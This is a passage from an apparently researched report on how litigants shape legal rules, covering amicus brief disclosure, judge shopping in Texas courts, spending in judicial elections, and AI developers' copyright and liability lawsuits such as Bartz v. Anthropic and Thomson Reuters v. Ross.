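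The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) then voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to remove the new-member requirement, noting that the extent of the problem was unclear. The committee that oversees all the federal rules unanimously approved the revised version on June 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must also approve it, and Congress then has time to block it, so it cannot take effect before December 1, 2027.

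Under the revised text, a group would have to name any nonmember, other than its lawyers, who gave or pledged more than $100 for the brief. It would also have to disclose whether a party or its lawyers wrote the brief, helped pay for it, or control the group. If the group left this out, a party or lawyer who knew would have to report it. Another provision discourages briefs that add nothing to what the parties have already raised.

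General donations would remain private, so the foundation in the example could still stay anonymous. The rule would not apply to briefs in the Supreme Court.

### Ways to check the facts

Disclosing who paid for a brief does not show whether its facts are true. Larsen proposed borrowing safeguards from trials and from federal agencies, which must publish the evidence behind a proposed regulation and answer serious criticism of it.

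The easiest of these proposals to adopt would require a public source for every factual claim and make groups disclose whether they paid for the research they cite. The trade group in *Nelson* would have had to provide a public source for its 88 percent figure or leave it out. But a strict rule would also exclude useful unpublished information, such as a police department's internal records.

Larsen also suggested letting each party file a short extra letter after the amicus briefs arrive, to challenge doubtful facts in them. This would let a party respond without giving up space in its main brief. But someone would have to check every brief within a few weeks, and a large company can pay for that more easily than an individual.

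The justices could announce which factual questions interest them when they agree to hear a case. More experts might then come forward, and the parties would know what to address. But the justices do not always know at that stage which facts will matter. They could also appoint a neutral expert to sort through the evidence, though experts may disagree about who represents their field. In a case against Walmart, for example, the American Sociological Association filed a brief supporting the methods of the plaintiffs' expert witness, a former president of the association. Other scholars objected that he had misused those methods.

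Larsen also proposes requiring the justices to respond to evidence that, if true, would undermine their decision. Under this rule, Kennedy would have had to explain in *Carhart* why he cited Reardon's work despite the studies that contradicted it. The rule would lengthen opinions, and no higher court could enforce it.

Justice Scalia preferred to leave disputed studies to trial courts, where opposing lawyers can expose flaws in their methods. The Supreme Court could send a case back for that purpose, but the parties would have to pay for more litigation over a fact that may matter mostly to other people.

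## Choosing the judge: where suits are filed and who pays for judicial elections

Trial judges decide which experts may testify, how fast a case moves and whether it reaches a jury, and they differ widely. O'Brien and colleagues found that a party's rank can help it before one judge and hurt it before another, so litigants have good reason to care which judge they get. In some federal courts, plaintiffs can choose the judge by deciding where to file. In most states, voters elect judges, and people with a stake in the rulings can spend money on the campaigns.

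### How a plaintiff can pick one judge

Forum shopping means filing in the court where a plaintiff expects the best result. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) points out that lawyers regard it as an ordinary part of their job. In judge shopping, the plaintiff goes further and picks the individual judge.

Venue rules limit which federal districts can hear a case. A plaintiff can usually sue where the defendant is based or where the main events took place. Someone suing the federal government can generally also file in their home district. National policies affect people everywhere, so a policy's opponents can often find a plaintiff in whichever district they prefer.

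Many districts have several divisions, each with its own courthouse. As Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) explain in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, federal law lets each district's judges decide how to assign cases and does not require random assignment. Most districts assign cases randomly, but according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), some assign a case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. If only one judge sits there, the plaintiff knows in advance who will hear the case.

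Suppose two of a district's ten judges would rule for the plaintiff. Random assignment gives the plaintiff a 20 percent chance of getting one of them. If one of the two is the only judge in a division, filing there raises the chance to 100 percent.

### Patent suits in East Texas and Waco

Until 2017, a patent owner could sue a company almost anywhere the company sold its products. Many chose the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology center. Klerman and Reilly (2016) report in *Forum Selling* that the district's share of the country's patent cases rose from 10 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2014 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. Part of that increase reflects a change in how cases were counted, because before September 2011 a patent owner could sue many unrelated companies in one case. In 2010, the district already had 25 percent of all patent defendants.

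Most of these cases went to Marshall, a town of about 23,000 people. To file there, a plaintiff only had to select Marshall from a menu in the court's electronic filing system. For years, a single judge, Rodney Gilstrap, received all of Marshall's patent cases, including 1,686 in 2015.

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court narrowed patent owners' choice of court. They now have to sue a company either in the state where the company is incorporated or in a district where it has allegedly infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. Apple closed its two stores in the Eastern District of Texas to avoid having a place of business there. The district's share of patent cases fell to about 10 percent.

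Patent owners then shifted their suits to Waco, in the Western District of Texas. They could still sue most large technology companies there because those companies have offices in Austin, which is in the same district. Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became Waco's only federal district judge in 2018 and gave speeches encouraging patent owners to file in his court. In the two years before his appointment, Waco had received five patent cases. The Texas Lawbook reports that the Western District received 978 in 2021, 95 percent of them in Albright's court. That was nearly a quarter of the national total.

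In July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered random assignment of Waco's patent cases among 12 judges, which should have given each about 8 percent. But Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) found that Albright still received between 36 and 65 percent in each of the first seven months. One reason was that the court kept sending him new cases related to his earlier ones. According to RPX's *East Texas Stayed in First Place in Q1*, a second order in May 2024 made parties justify requests for such assignments.

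The 2022 order reduced filings in Waco but sent patent owners back to Marshall. A plaintiff there had a 90 percent chance of getting Gilstrap, compared with a one-in-13 chance of getting Albright in Waco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District*. Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026) reports that the Eastern District received 1,245 new patent cases in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier. Gilstrap alone handled 19 percent of the country's new patent litigation that year, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026).

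### Courts that compete for cases

Klerman and Reilly argue that some judges want more cases and change their procedures to attract them, a practice they call forum selling. Plaintiffs usually choose the court without the defendant's input, so a judge who wants more cases has to please plaintiffs. Even a few such judges can attract many cases, because plaintiffs from all over the country can file with them.

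The incentives are different when two companies agree in a contract which court will hear any future dispute. Neither knows which of them will sue, so both want a fair and efficient court. Klerman and Reilly think competition for these cases can improve courts, and they give New York's specialist commercial courts as an example.

East Texas attracted patent suits mainly because cases there were hard to end early. A defendant can normally ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Between 2000 and mid-2015, East Texas judges resolved 0.8 percent of patent cases this way, compared with 3.7 percent in other districts. They also required patent litigants, but not others, to get permission before requesting summary judgment.

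Suppose a company is certain it has not infringed a patent. It will pay no more than $400,000 to settle if it can end the case before trial for that amount, but it may pay up to $2 million if it would otherwise have to go through a $2 million trial. A judge whose procedures make it harder to end cases before trial can therefore help the patent owner get a larger settlement, even if the judge never rules on the patent.

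Defenders of the Eastern District replied that its judges were fast, predictable and experienced. Klerman and Reilly tested this by looking at companies that expect a patent claim and sue first, asking a court to declare that they have not infringed. If those qualities explained the district's popularity, these companies should have chosen it too. It received 15.1 percent of all patent cases but only 2.5 percent of these suits. In 2012 and 2013, companies filed 37 such suits in which every patent owner was based in the district. They could certainly have filed all 37 there, but they filed only two.

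The former chief judge of the Western District of Pennsylvania wanted to attract patent cases from other states. The court adopted special rules for patent cases, but its procedures did not favor patent owners. It continued to receive between 11 and 39 patent cases in most years, with no upward trend.

The judges' motives are harder to establish. Federal judges earn the same salary however many cases they hear. T. John Ward, Gilstrap's predecessor in Marshall, said he had sought out patent cases because he enjoyed the intellectual challenge. The cases also brought work to local lawyers and customers to hotels, and Samsung, a frequent defendant, sponsored an ice rink across the street from the courthouse. Klerman and Reilly suggest that such benefits may have influenced the judges without their realizing it.

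Filing in East Texas strengthens a patent owner's bargaining position more than it helps the owner shape precedent. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from every district, so the patent owner cannot choose the judges who set binding precedent. The Federal Circuit can also correct some of the procedures that attract plaintiffs. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, it overturned Judge Albright's refusals to transfer cases to other districts more than 20 times. Over roughly the same period, all the other federal appeals courts combined overturned one such refusal by a trial judge.

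### Suits against federal policy

In suits over government policy, the choice of district also determines which appeals court will hear the case. The Fifth Circuit, one of the most conservative, hears appeals from Texas and Louisiana, so a state or advocacy group that wants a conservative precedent has reason to file there for the appeals court as well as the trial judge.

Under President Obama, conservative plaintiffs brought cases in Wichita Falls, Texas, to Judge Reed O'Connor, who blocked a rule on transgender students' access to bathrooms. Under President Biden, they often filed in Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk's court in Amarillo. Kacsmaryk had worked for a conservative Christian legal group before his appointment. A group of anti-abortion doctors incorporated in Amarillo in 2022 and sued there a few months later over the abortion drug mifepristone. Kacsmaryk ruled for them, but in 2024 the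 Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing.

A temporary victory can still be valuable because, as the Brennan Center points out, it may delay a national policy for months even if the Supreme Court eventually reverses the trial judge. The American Bar Association (ABA 2023) cited a list of 19 challenges to federal policy that Texas had filed in federal courts within the state. Eighteen went to judges appointed by presidents of the same party.

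Liberal plaintiffs have also chosen favorable districts, particularly under President Trump, but usually ones where several judges share the cases. Daniel and Alex Klerman compared challenges to immigration policy under Biden and Trump and found forum shopping by both liberal and conservative plaintiffs, but judge shopping only by conservatives, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026).

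Litigants who can choose the district but not the judge can still improve their odds if their allies file suits in other districts. If five groups sue over the same policy in five districts, and each has a 30 percent chance of drawing a judge who will block it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent. This strategy mattered most when one judge could block a policy for everyone through a universal injunction, a power the Supreme Court has since restricted.

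The federal government can also choose where it sues. Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* reports that the Federal Trade Commission renewed the debate over judge-shopping by suing a transgender health organization in a conservative-friendly Texas district. In a partisan commentary, *Trump’s DOJ Lost in Five Cities*, Fanone (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department has steered important cases to the Northern District of Texas, where O'Connor is now chief judge.

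### The 2024 guidance

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference adopted a policy against judge shopping in civil suits that ask a court to block or require enforcement of a state law statewide or a federal law nationwide. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) advises districts to assign these cases at random among all their judges, on the grounds that having a local judge matters less when the ruling will affect people far beyond the local community.

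For other civil cases, including patent cases, the guidance advises courts to avoid assignment rules that make a case likely to go to a particular judge, unless there is a good reason to hear the case there. Courts could share a single-judge division's cases with judges elsewhere in the district, as some already did. In a 2023 letter, Senator Chuck Schumer pointed to the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri as examples for Texas to follow.

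The policy met immediate resistance. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit said the Judicial Conference had given in to political pressure, and critics pointed out that Congress had left case assignment to each district. Within days, the Conference clarified that its policy was a recommendation. At the end of March, the Northern District of Texas declined to follow it. Its chief judge wrote that "the consensus was not to make any change", according to the ABA Journal. CNN (2024) asked the chief judges of other Texas districts with single-judge divisions about their plans but received no answer.

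A judge can still transfer a case that has little connection to the district. Judge Mark Pittman of Fort Worth did so when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged a federal limit on credit-card late fees in his court. He sent the case to Washington, D.C., in an order that gave ABA Journal's *'Venue Is Not a Continental Breakfast'* its title. The Fifth Circuit soon reversed the transfer.

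According to Klerman and Klerman, the limited evidence available by September 2026 suggested that the guidance had not reduced judge shopping. They propose assigning cases of national importance at random among judges across the country. This would make choosing a district pointless, but some parties would have to litigate far from home. A Republican senator has introduced a narrower bill, but court observers doubt it would make much difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

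*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* instead suggests giving both sides some choice of judge. For example, each side could reject one judge, as some states already allow. That would reduce the plaintiff's advantage, but a frequent litigant would probably know more about which judge to reject.

### Elected judges and where their money comes from

Plaintiffs can also shop among state courts, where many judges depend on local voters and donors. Klerman and Reilly describe Madison County, Illinois, which attracted asbestos cases from around the country. Critics said the judge there rarely ended cases before trial and scheduled so many at once that defendants had to settle. Klerman and Reilly caution that there are few rigorous studies of such counties, and that defense lawyers wrote most of the existing ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers were the main donors to judicial campaigns in these counties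 until the mid-2000s, when businesses began to finance rival candidates.

Voters in 38 states help choose the judges of their highest court. In 22 of these states, candidates can run against each other, and some ballots show their political parties. In the other 16, an official, usually the governor, appoints a judge, and voters later decide whether to keep that judge in office.

Supporters can give money to a candidate's campaign, though many states limit these contributions. They can also pay for their own advertisements or give to an outside group, and courts have struck down most limits on independent spending. An outside group may have a name that doesn't identify its donors. A business group that mainly wants to limit damages awards may pay for advertisements about crime.

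A state's highest court has the final word on the state's contract, insurance and injury law. A friendly judge on that court may therefore be worth far more than a win in one case to a company with a large stake in what the rule is, or to injury lawyers who expect many similar cases.

### The Massey and State Farm cases

In 2002, a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies for driving them out of business. In 2004, when Massey was planning to appeal to the state's highest court, the company's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin defeat one of the court's justices. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Blankenship gave $1,000, the legal limit, to Benjamin's campaign and almost $2.5 million to a group called And For The Sake Of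 The Kids, and he spent the rest independently.

Benjamin won with about 53 percent of the vote. He refused to withdraw from Massey's appeal and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award. Spending $3 million to avoid a $50 million judgment would have been a reasonable investment if it raised the chance of reversal by just 6 percentage points.

In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required Benjamin to withdraw. It was enough that someone with a personal stake in the case had a "significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on it while the case was pending or imminent, so Caperton did not have to prove actual bias. To assess that influence, courts should consider how large the spending was compared with the rest of the money in the race and how it appeared to affect the result.

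Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the test was too vague and listed 40 questions it left open, such as how much money is too much. Massey still won when the West Virginia court reheard the appeal without Benjamin, because the justices held that a contract required Caperton to sue in Virginia.

*Caperton* protects an opponent in a particular case, but does little to stop a repeat player from spending on elections to influence future rulings. A company or group of lawyers can support a candidate years before a relevant dispute arises. Spending that early is unlikely to force the judge to withdraw, even if they expect to benefit in hundreds of later cases.

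A 2004 race in southern Illinois for a seat on the state's highest court involved even more money. State Farm, the insurer, was appealing to that court a judgment of more than $1 billion in a suit by customers who said it paid for inferior parts when repairing their cars. Businesses supported Lloyd Karmeier, a Republican, and plaintiffs' lawyers and unions supported Gordon Maag, a Democrat. The candidates raised more than $9 million between them, then a national record for a judicial race. Karmeier won, did not withdraw from State Farm's case, and voted with the majority to throw out the judgment in 2005.

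State Farm's customers later brought a racketeering suit, accusing the company of secretly organizing and financing much of Karmeier's campaign and then hiding its role from the court. State Farm denied this, but in 2018, as the trial was about to begin, it agreed to pay $250 million, about a quarter of the judgment it had escaped. The case ended without a ruling on whether the accusation was true.

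### Do donations change rulings?

In *The Partisan Price of Justice* (2011), Michael Kang and the law professor Joanna Shepherd compared donations with judges' votes in supreme court decisions from many states between 1995 and 1998. Judges who had received more money from business groups voted in favor of businesses more often. The relationship was clear in states with partisan elections but not in those with nonpartisan ones.

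Shepherd's *Justice at Risk* (2013) looked at more than 2,300 business cases from 2010 to 2012. She estimated that a justice who received half their contributions from business groups would vote for business almost two-thirds of the time. The relationship between contributions and votes was stronger for Democratic justices than for Republicans, perhaps because Republicans tended to favor business regardless of who financed them.

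Businesses prefer to support candidates who already agree with them, so these comparisons would show a link between donations and votes even if no judge ever changed a vote to please a donor. The researchers adjusted for the judges' party and other differences, but such adjustments cannot account for everything a donor knows about a candidate.

Kang and Shepherd's book *Free to Judge* (2023) uses a better test. Some states make judges retire at a fixed age, so a judge in a final term no longer needs campaign money. If donors merely chose like-minded candidates, the relationship between donations and votes should be just as strong in that last term. Kang and Shepherd found that it weakened, which suggests that the prospect of another campaign influences judges. The evidence is still indirect, since these older judges may differ from others in other ways.

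It may not matter to a donor who wants a more favorable rule which explanation is right. A company gains as much from electing a judge who sincerely agrees with it as from influencing one who does not. Electing a like-minded judge resembles the work of networks that recommend candidates for appointed judgeships, and recusal rules do not prevent it.

### When the spending fails

Expensive campaigns can fail because the other side also has money, or because voters dislike the donors. In 2014, Karmeier needed 60 percent of the vote to keep his seat. Plaintiffs' law firms, including some with large cases before the court, spent about $2 million against him in the final weeks. He kept his seat with just under 61 percent.

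The Wisconsin Supreme Court race of April 2025 cost more than $100 million, roughly double the previous national record for a judicial election, set in the same state two years earlier. The result would decide whether liberals or conservatives held a majority on the court. Elon Musk and groups he financed spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Musk's car company, Tesla, had sued Wisconsin that January over a law that stops carmakers from running their own dealerships, so he may have had a business interest in the court as well as a political one.

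Unions backed the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, while a challenge to the state's limits on public employees' bargaining rights was moving through the courts. Wealthy Democrats, including George Soros and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, gave millions to the state party that supported her. Crawford won by about 10 percentage points. Outside groups spent more on Schimel than on her, but her campaign raised more than his, so the result does not show that money made no difference.

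## AI developers as litigants over copyright and liability

AI developers have a large stake in the rules of copyright law, because dozens of lawsuits concern whether they needed permission to train their models on other people's work. Court records show where each side filed, what it argued, who supported it and whether it settled, but rarely why. For example, a company that settles may keep a useful ruling even if it settled for other reasons.

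### Fair use in brief

Training a large language model involves copying huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In the United States, copying without permission is lawful if it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor weighs more in the copier's favor if the use is transformative, meaning it gives the material a new purpose or character.

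AI developers say their models learn patterns from the training text and produce something new. Writers, publishers and record labels reply that the resulting products compete with the works the developers copied.

### Two trial rulings and a $1.5 billion settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in San Francisco in 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train Claude on their books and to scan printed books the company had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, and he later let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners of the pirated books.

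Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and the court approved the settlement on July 21, 2026. The settlement covers past copying but does not license future training. It also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review either half of Alsup's ruling. Anthropic cites the half on training as current law, though a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

Anthropic ended up in the same position as a repeat player that settles its weak claims and keeps its favorable rulings. But the money at stake is enough to explain the settlement, and a company with no interest in precedent might have made the same deal. Copyright law allows awards of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest reserved for willful infringement. For the roughly 480,000 books in the settlement, the total could have been anywhere from $360 million to $72 billion. At a 2 percent chance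 of the maximum, Anthropic's expected loss would have been about what it agreed to pay.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for a developer in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was transformative but gave more weight to market harm. He reasoned that a model that can produce endless romance novels could flood the market and reduce human authors' sales, even if it never repeats one of their sentences. Alsup had compared such competition to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the analogy because schoolchildren could not produce competing books on that scale.

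Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of this harm. Chhabria wrote that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful, and that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. The case was not a class action, so other authors can still sue. The opinion describes the evidence they would need, so it may help Meta's future opponents more than Meta.

### The first appellate ruling came from a defunct startup

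The first case to reach an appeals court was Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, which the large developers did not choose. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Three University of Toronto students founded Ross to build a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions.

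In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves explains that Ross trained its AI on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they graded as great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question.

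Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. A closed company expects no more disputes of this kind, so Ross had little reason to drop its appeal for the sake of other developers. The appeal also came before the case was over, because the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, sent the main questions to the Third Circuit at both parties' request.

Ross, a small company, presented its appeal as a case about the whole industry. Its lawyer said at the June argument that the ruling against Ross threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit 2026, transcript). Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross had also cited filings by Anthropic, a large developer, in an unrelated lawsuit against the Defense Department as evidence that fair use in AI training was vital to national security.

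Thomson Reuters wanted a narrow ruling, which was easier to win. "This is not a generative AI case," it wrote in its brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, and it accepted that copying to train AI might be fair in other circumstances. Thomson Reuters also trains its own AI products, so it may not have wanted a broad rule against training, but nothing in the brief establishes that motive.

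On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court applied the four fair use factors.

- **Purpose.** Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. The judges asked what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best".
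- **Nature of the work.** This factor slightly favored Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.
- **Amount.** Ross had copied a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But each headnote was a complete work, and Ross had taken more than it needed.
- **Market harm.** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched.

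Ross relied on two lines of precedent. Courts had allowed Google to scan whole libraries, but Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead people to buy one. Courts had also let programmers copy code when they had to, for example to make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross did not have to copy the headnotes, because it had about ten million court opinions that were free to use.

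Ross's system generated no text of its own, which limits what the ruling means for chatbots. A developer can argue that a chatbot does many things a novel or a newspaper cannot. But a judge who considers the finished product's purpose, as the Third Circuit did, might also rule against a chatbot that replaces a newspaper as a source of the day's news. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected tests of the ruling's reach almost immediately.

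Advocates read the decision in line with their existing positions. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This is a serious objection to protecting headnotes, because an editor who must state a legal point briefly and accurately has few choices of words.

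The same appeals court had helped developers five months earlier, when it refused to stop a company called UpCodes from using copyrighted technical standards and found the use transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought AI developers might benefit from the precedent but would find it hard to apply. Ross asked the judges to reverse based on that decision, but they did not.

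The *Ross* ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so rights holders could sue them there to benefit from the precedent, although a company could ask the judge to transfer the case.

*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case on December 2 and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court. The large developers can file briefs urging the justices to take the case, or they can stay silent and hope that a generative AI case with better facts gets there first.

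### The OpenAI cases in New York

A better candidate may come from the federal court in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, a panel of federal judges combined a dozen such cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. OpenAI had asked the panel to send them to Northern California. The request is evidence that OpenAI cared which court heard the cases, though its headquarters in San Francisco gave it an ordinary reason to ask.

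Appeals from Stein's court go to the Second Circuit, which has useful precedents for both sides. It upheld Google's book scanning in 2015, in another Authors Guild suit. But in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it ruled against an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles without paying for licenses.

In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On November 6 he allowed 56 amicus briefs, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. That is more than three times the recent average for a Supreme Court case, so the filers probably expect an appeal.

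| Position | Some of the groups that filed |
|---|---|
| For the writers and publishers | News/Media Alliance, Association of American Publishers, Copyright Alliance, Recording Industry Association of America, National Music Publishers' Association, SAG-AFTRA, Writers Guilds of America |
| For OpenAI and Microsoft | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, American Library Association, Authors Alliance, Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice, Midjourney, Runway, Khosla Ventures |
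| For neither side | Wikimedia Foundation, Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice |

Many of the filers have a stake in the rule. Midjourney and Runway sell image and video generators and have faced copyright suits, and Khosla Ventures is an early investor in OpenAI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association had already filed a brief in the Ross appeal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

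A brief's official label may not show which side it helps. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, said they were not advocating any outcome, but they argued that licenses for AI training are workable. Hendrix notes that this argument favors the plaintiffs.

### How licensing deals become evidence

Licenses matter because of the market-harm factor. If a developer copies a book without paying, the publisher loses the fee it could have charged. Counting that fee as harm can be circular, because the publisher is entitled to a fee only if the copying was not fair use. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit therefore counted lost fees only in markets that already existed or were likely to develop. The publishers had set up a clearinghouse that sold photocopying licenses, so they could show a working market.

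Judges have disagreed about whether AI training has such a market. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, but Bibas counted them in *Ross*. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports that Thomson Reuters defended its claims of harm to both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for training data on appeal. The case was easier than most because Ross was selling a direct replacement for Westlaw.

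Every licensing deal gives rights holders more evidence that a licensing market exists. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024, and the New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI. A developer can reply that it was paying for something else, such as access to archives or permission to display articles in a chatbot's answers. Publishers also have a financial reason to sign deals, apart from any litigation.

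The record labels are repeat players that have brought copyright suits for decades. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued two makers of AI music generators, Suno in Boston and Udio in New York, on the same day. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. These settlements included licenses for future services, so they are better evidence of a licensing market than Anthropic's payment for pirated books.

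Music publishers sued Anthropic in Nashville, the center of country music publishing, over its use of song lyrics, but the judge there transferred the case to California. In March 2025 the California judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. She would not assume that a market for training licenses existed before anyone had decided whether developers needed them.

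### Injury and defamation suits

Lawsuits alleging that a chatbot harmed someone raise the question of whether its answers are a product or speech. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product, but courts have been reluctant to apply that rule to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The First Amendment also protects much speech, even when it causes harm.

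Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

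In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeals court will review the Florida ruling. The companies may have feared an appellate precedent, but the prospect of a jury trial over a child's death is also a strong reason to settle.

That settlement did not cover the suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company in a California state court that August, and more families sued in November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said he had violated its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

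OpenAI has also taken a defamation claim to judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist did not believe the claim and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and Walters had suffered no loss. The facts strongly favored OpenAI. A few months later, Meta settled a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias.

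The two outcomes fit the theory of selective settlement, but they involved different companies. Testing the theory would require a list of the claims one company had received, including those it settled before anyone sued.

Some plaintiffs seek a court order for which money would be no substitute. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Their first obstacle may be standing, because California's main unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement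 if it had to divert resources to respond to the allegedly unfair practice.

### Which harms reach federal court

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines 559 federal opinions in which AI was part of the dispute, based on a search completed in April 2026. In 217 of them, the issue was the use of AI in the lawsuit itself, such as a party filing chatbot-written documents. The paper compares the rest with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

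| Subject in the opinions | Federal opinions | Closest match in the database | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | Devaluation of human creative and economic effort | 2 |
| Data protection | 43 | Privacy and security | 76 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 |
| No clear match | – | AI system failures and limitations | 261 |
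| No clear match | – | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The database does not count most copyright disputes as incidents, and one lawsuit can produce several opinions. The study also leaves out state courts, where the Raine family sued. Even so, the difference in discrimination cases is large enough to suggest that many people with complaints never get a federal ruling.

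Copyright owners have an established legal claim, and many can collect fixed damages without proving how much they lost. Some are large companies that can afford to sue. Corporations were the plaintiffs in 138 of the opinions, and 59 percent of those involved intellectual property. By contrast, a job applicant rejected by a hiring system may not know that it treated them unfairly. If they sue a government under the Constitution, they generally have to prove intentional discrimination, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the system reached its decision.

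Yu and Hutson also point to defenses that end cases before a judge considers whether the AI system caused harm. Social media companies often invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many companies also require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent. An arbitration requirement is easy to see, unlike the motive for a settlement, because the clause has to appear in the company's terms of service.

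## What one AI system could do across millions of disputes

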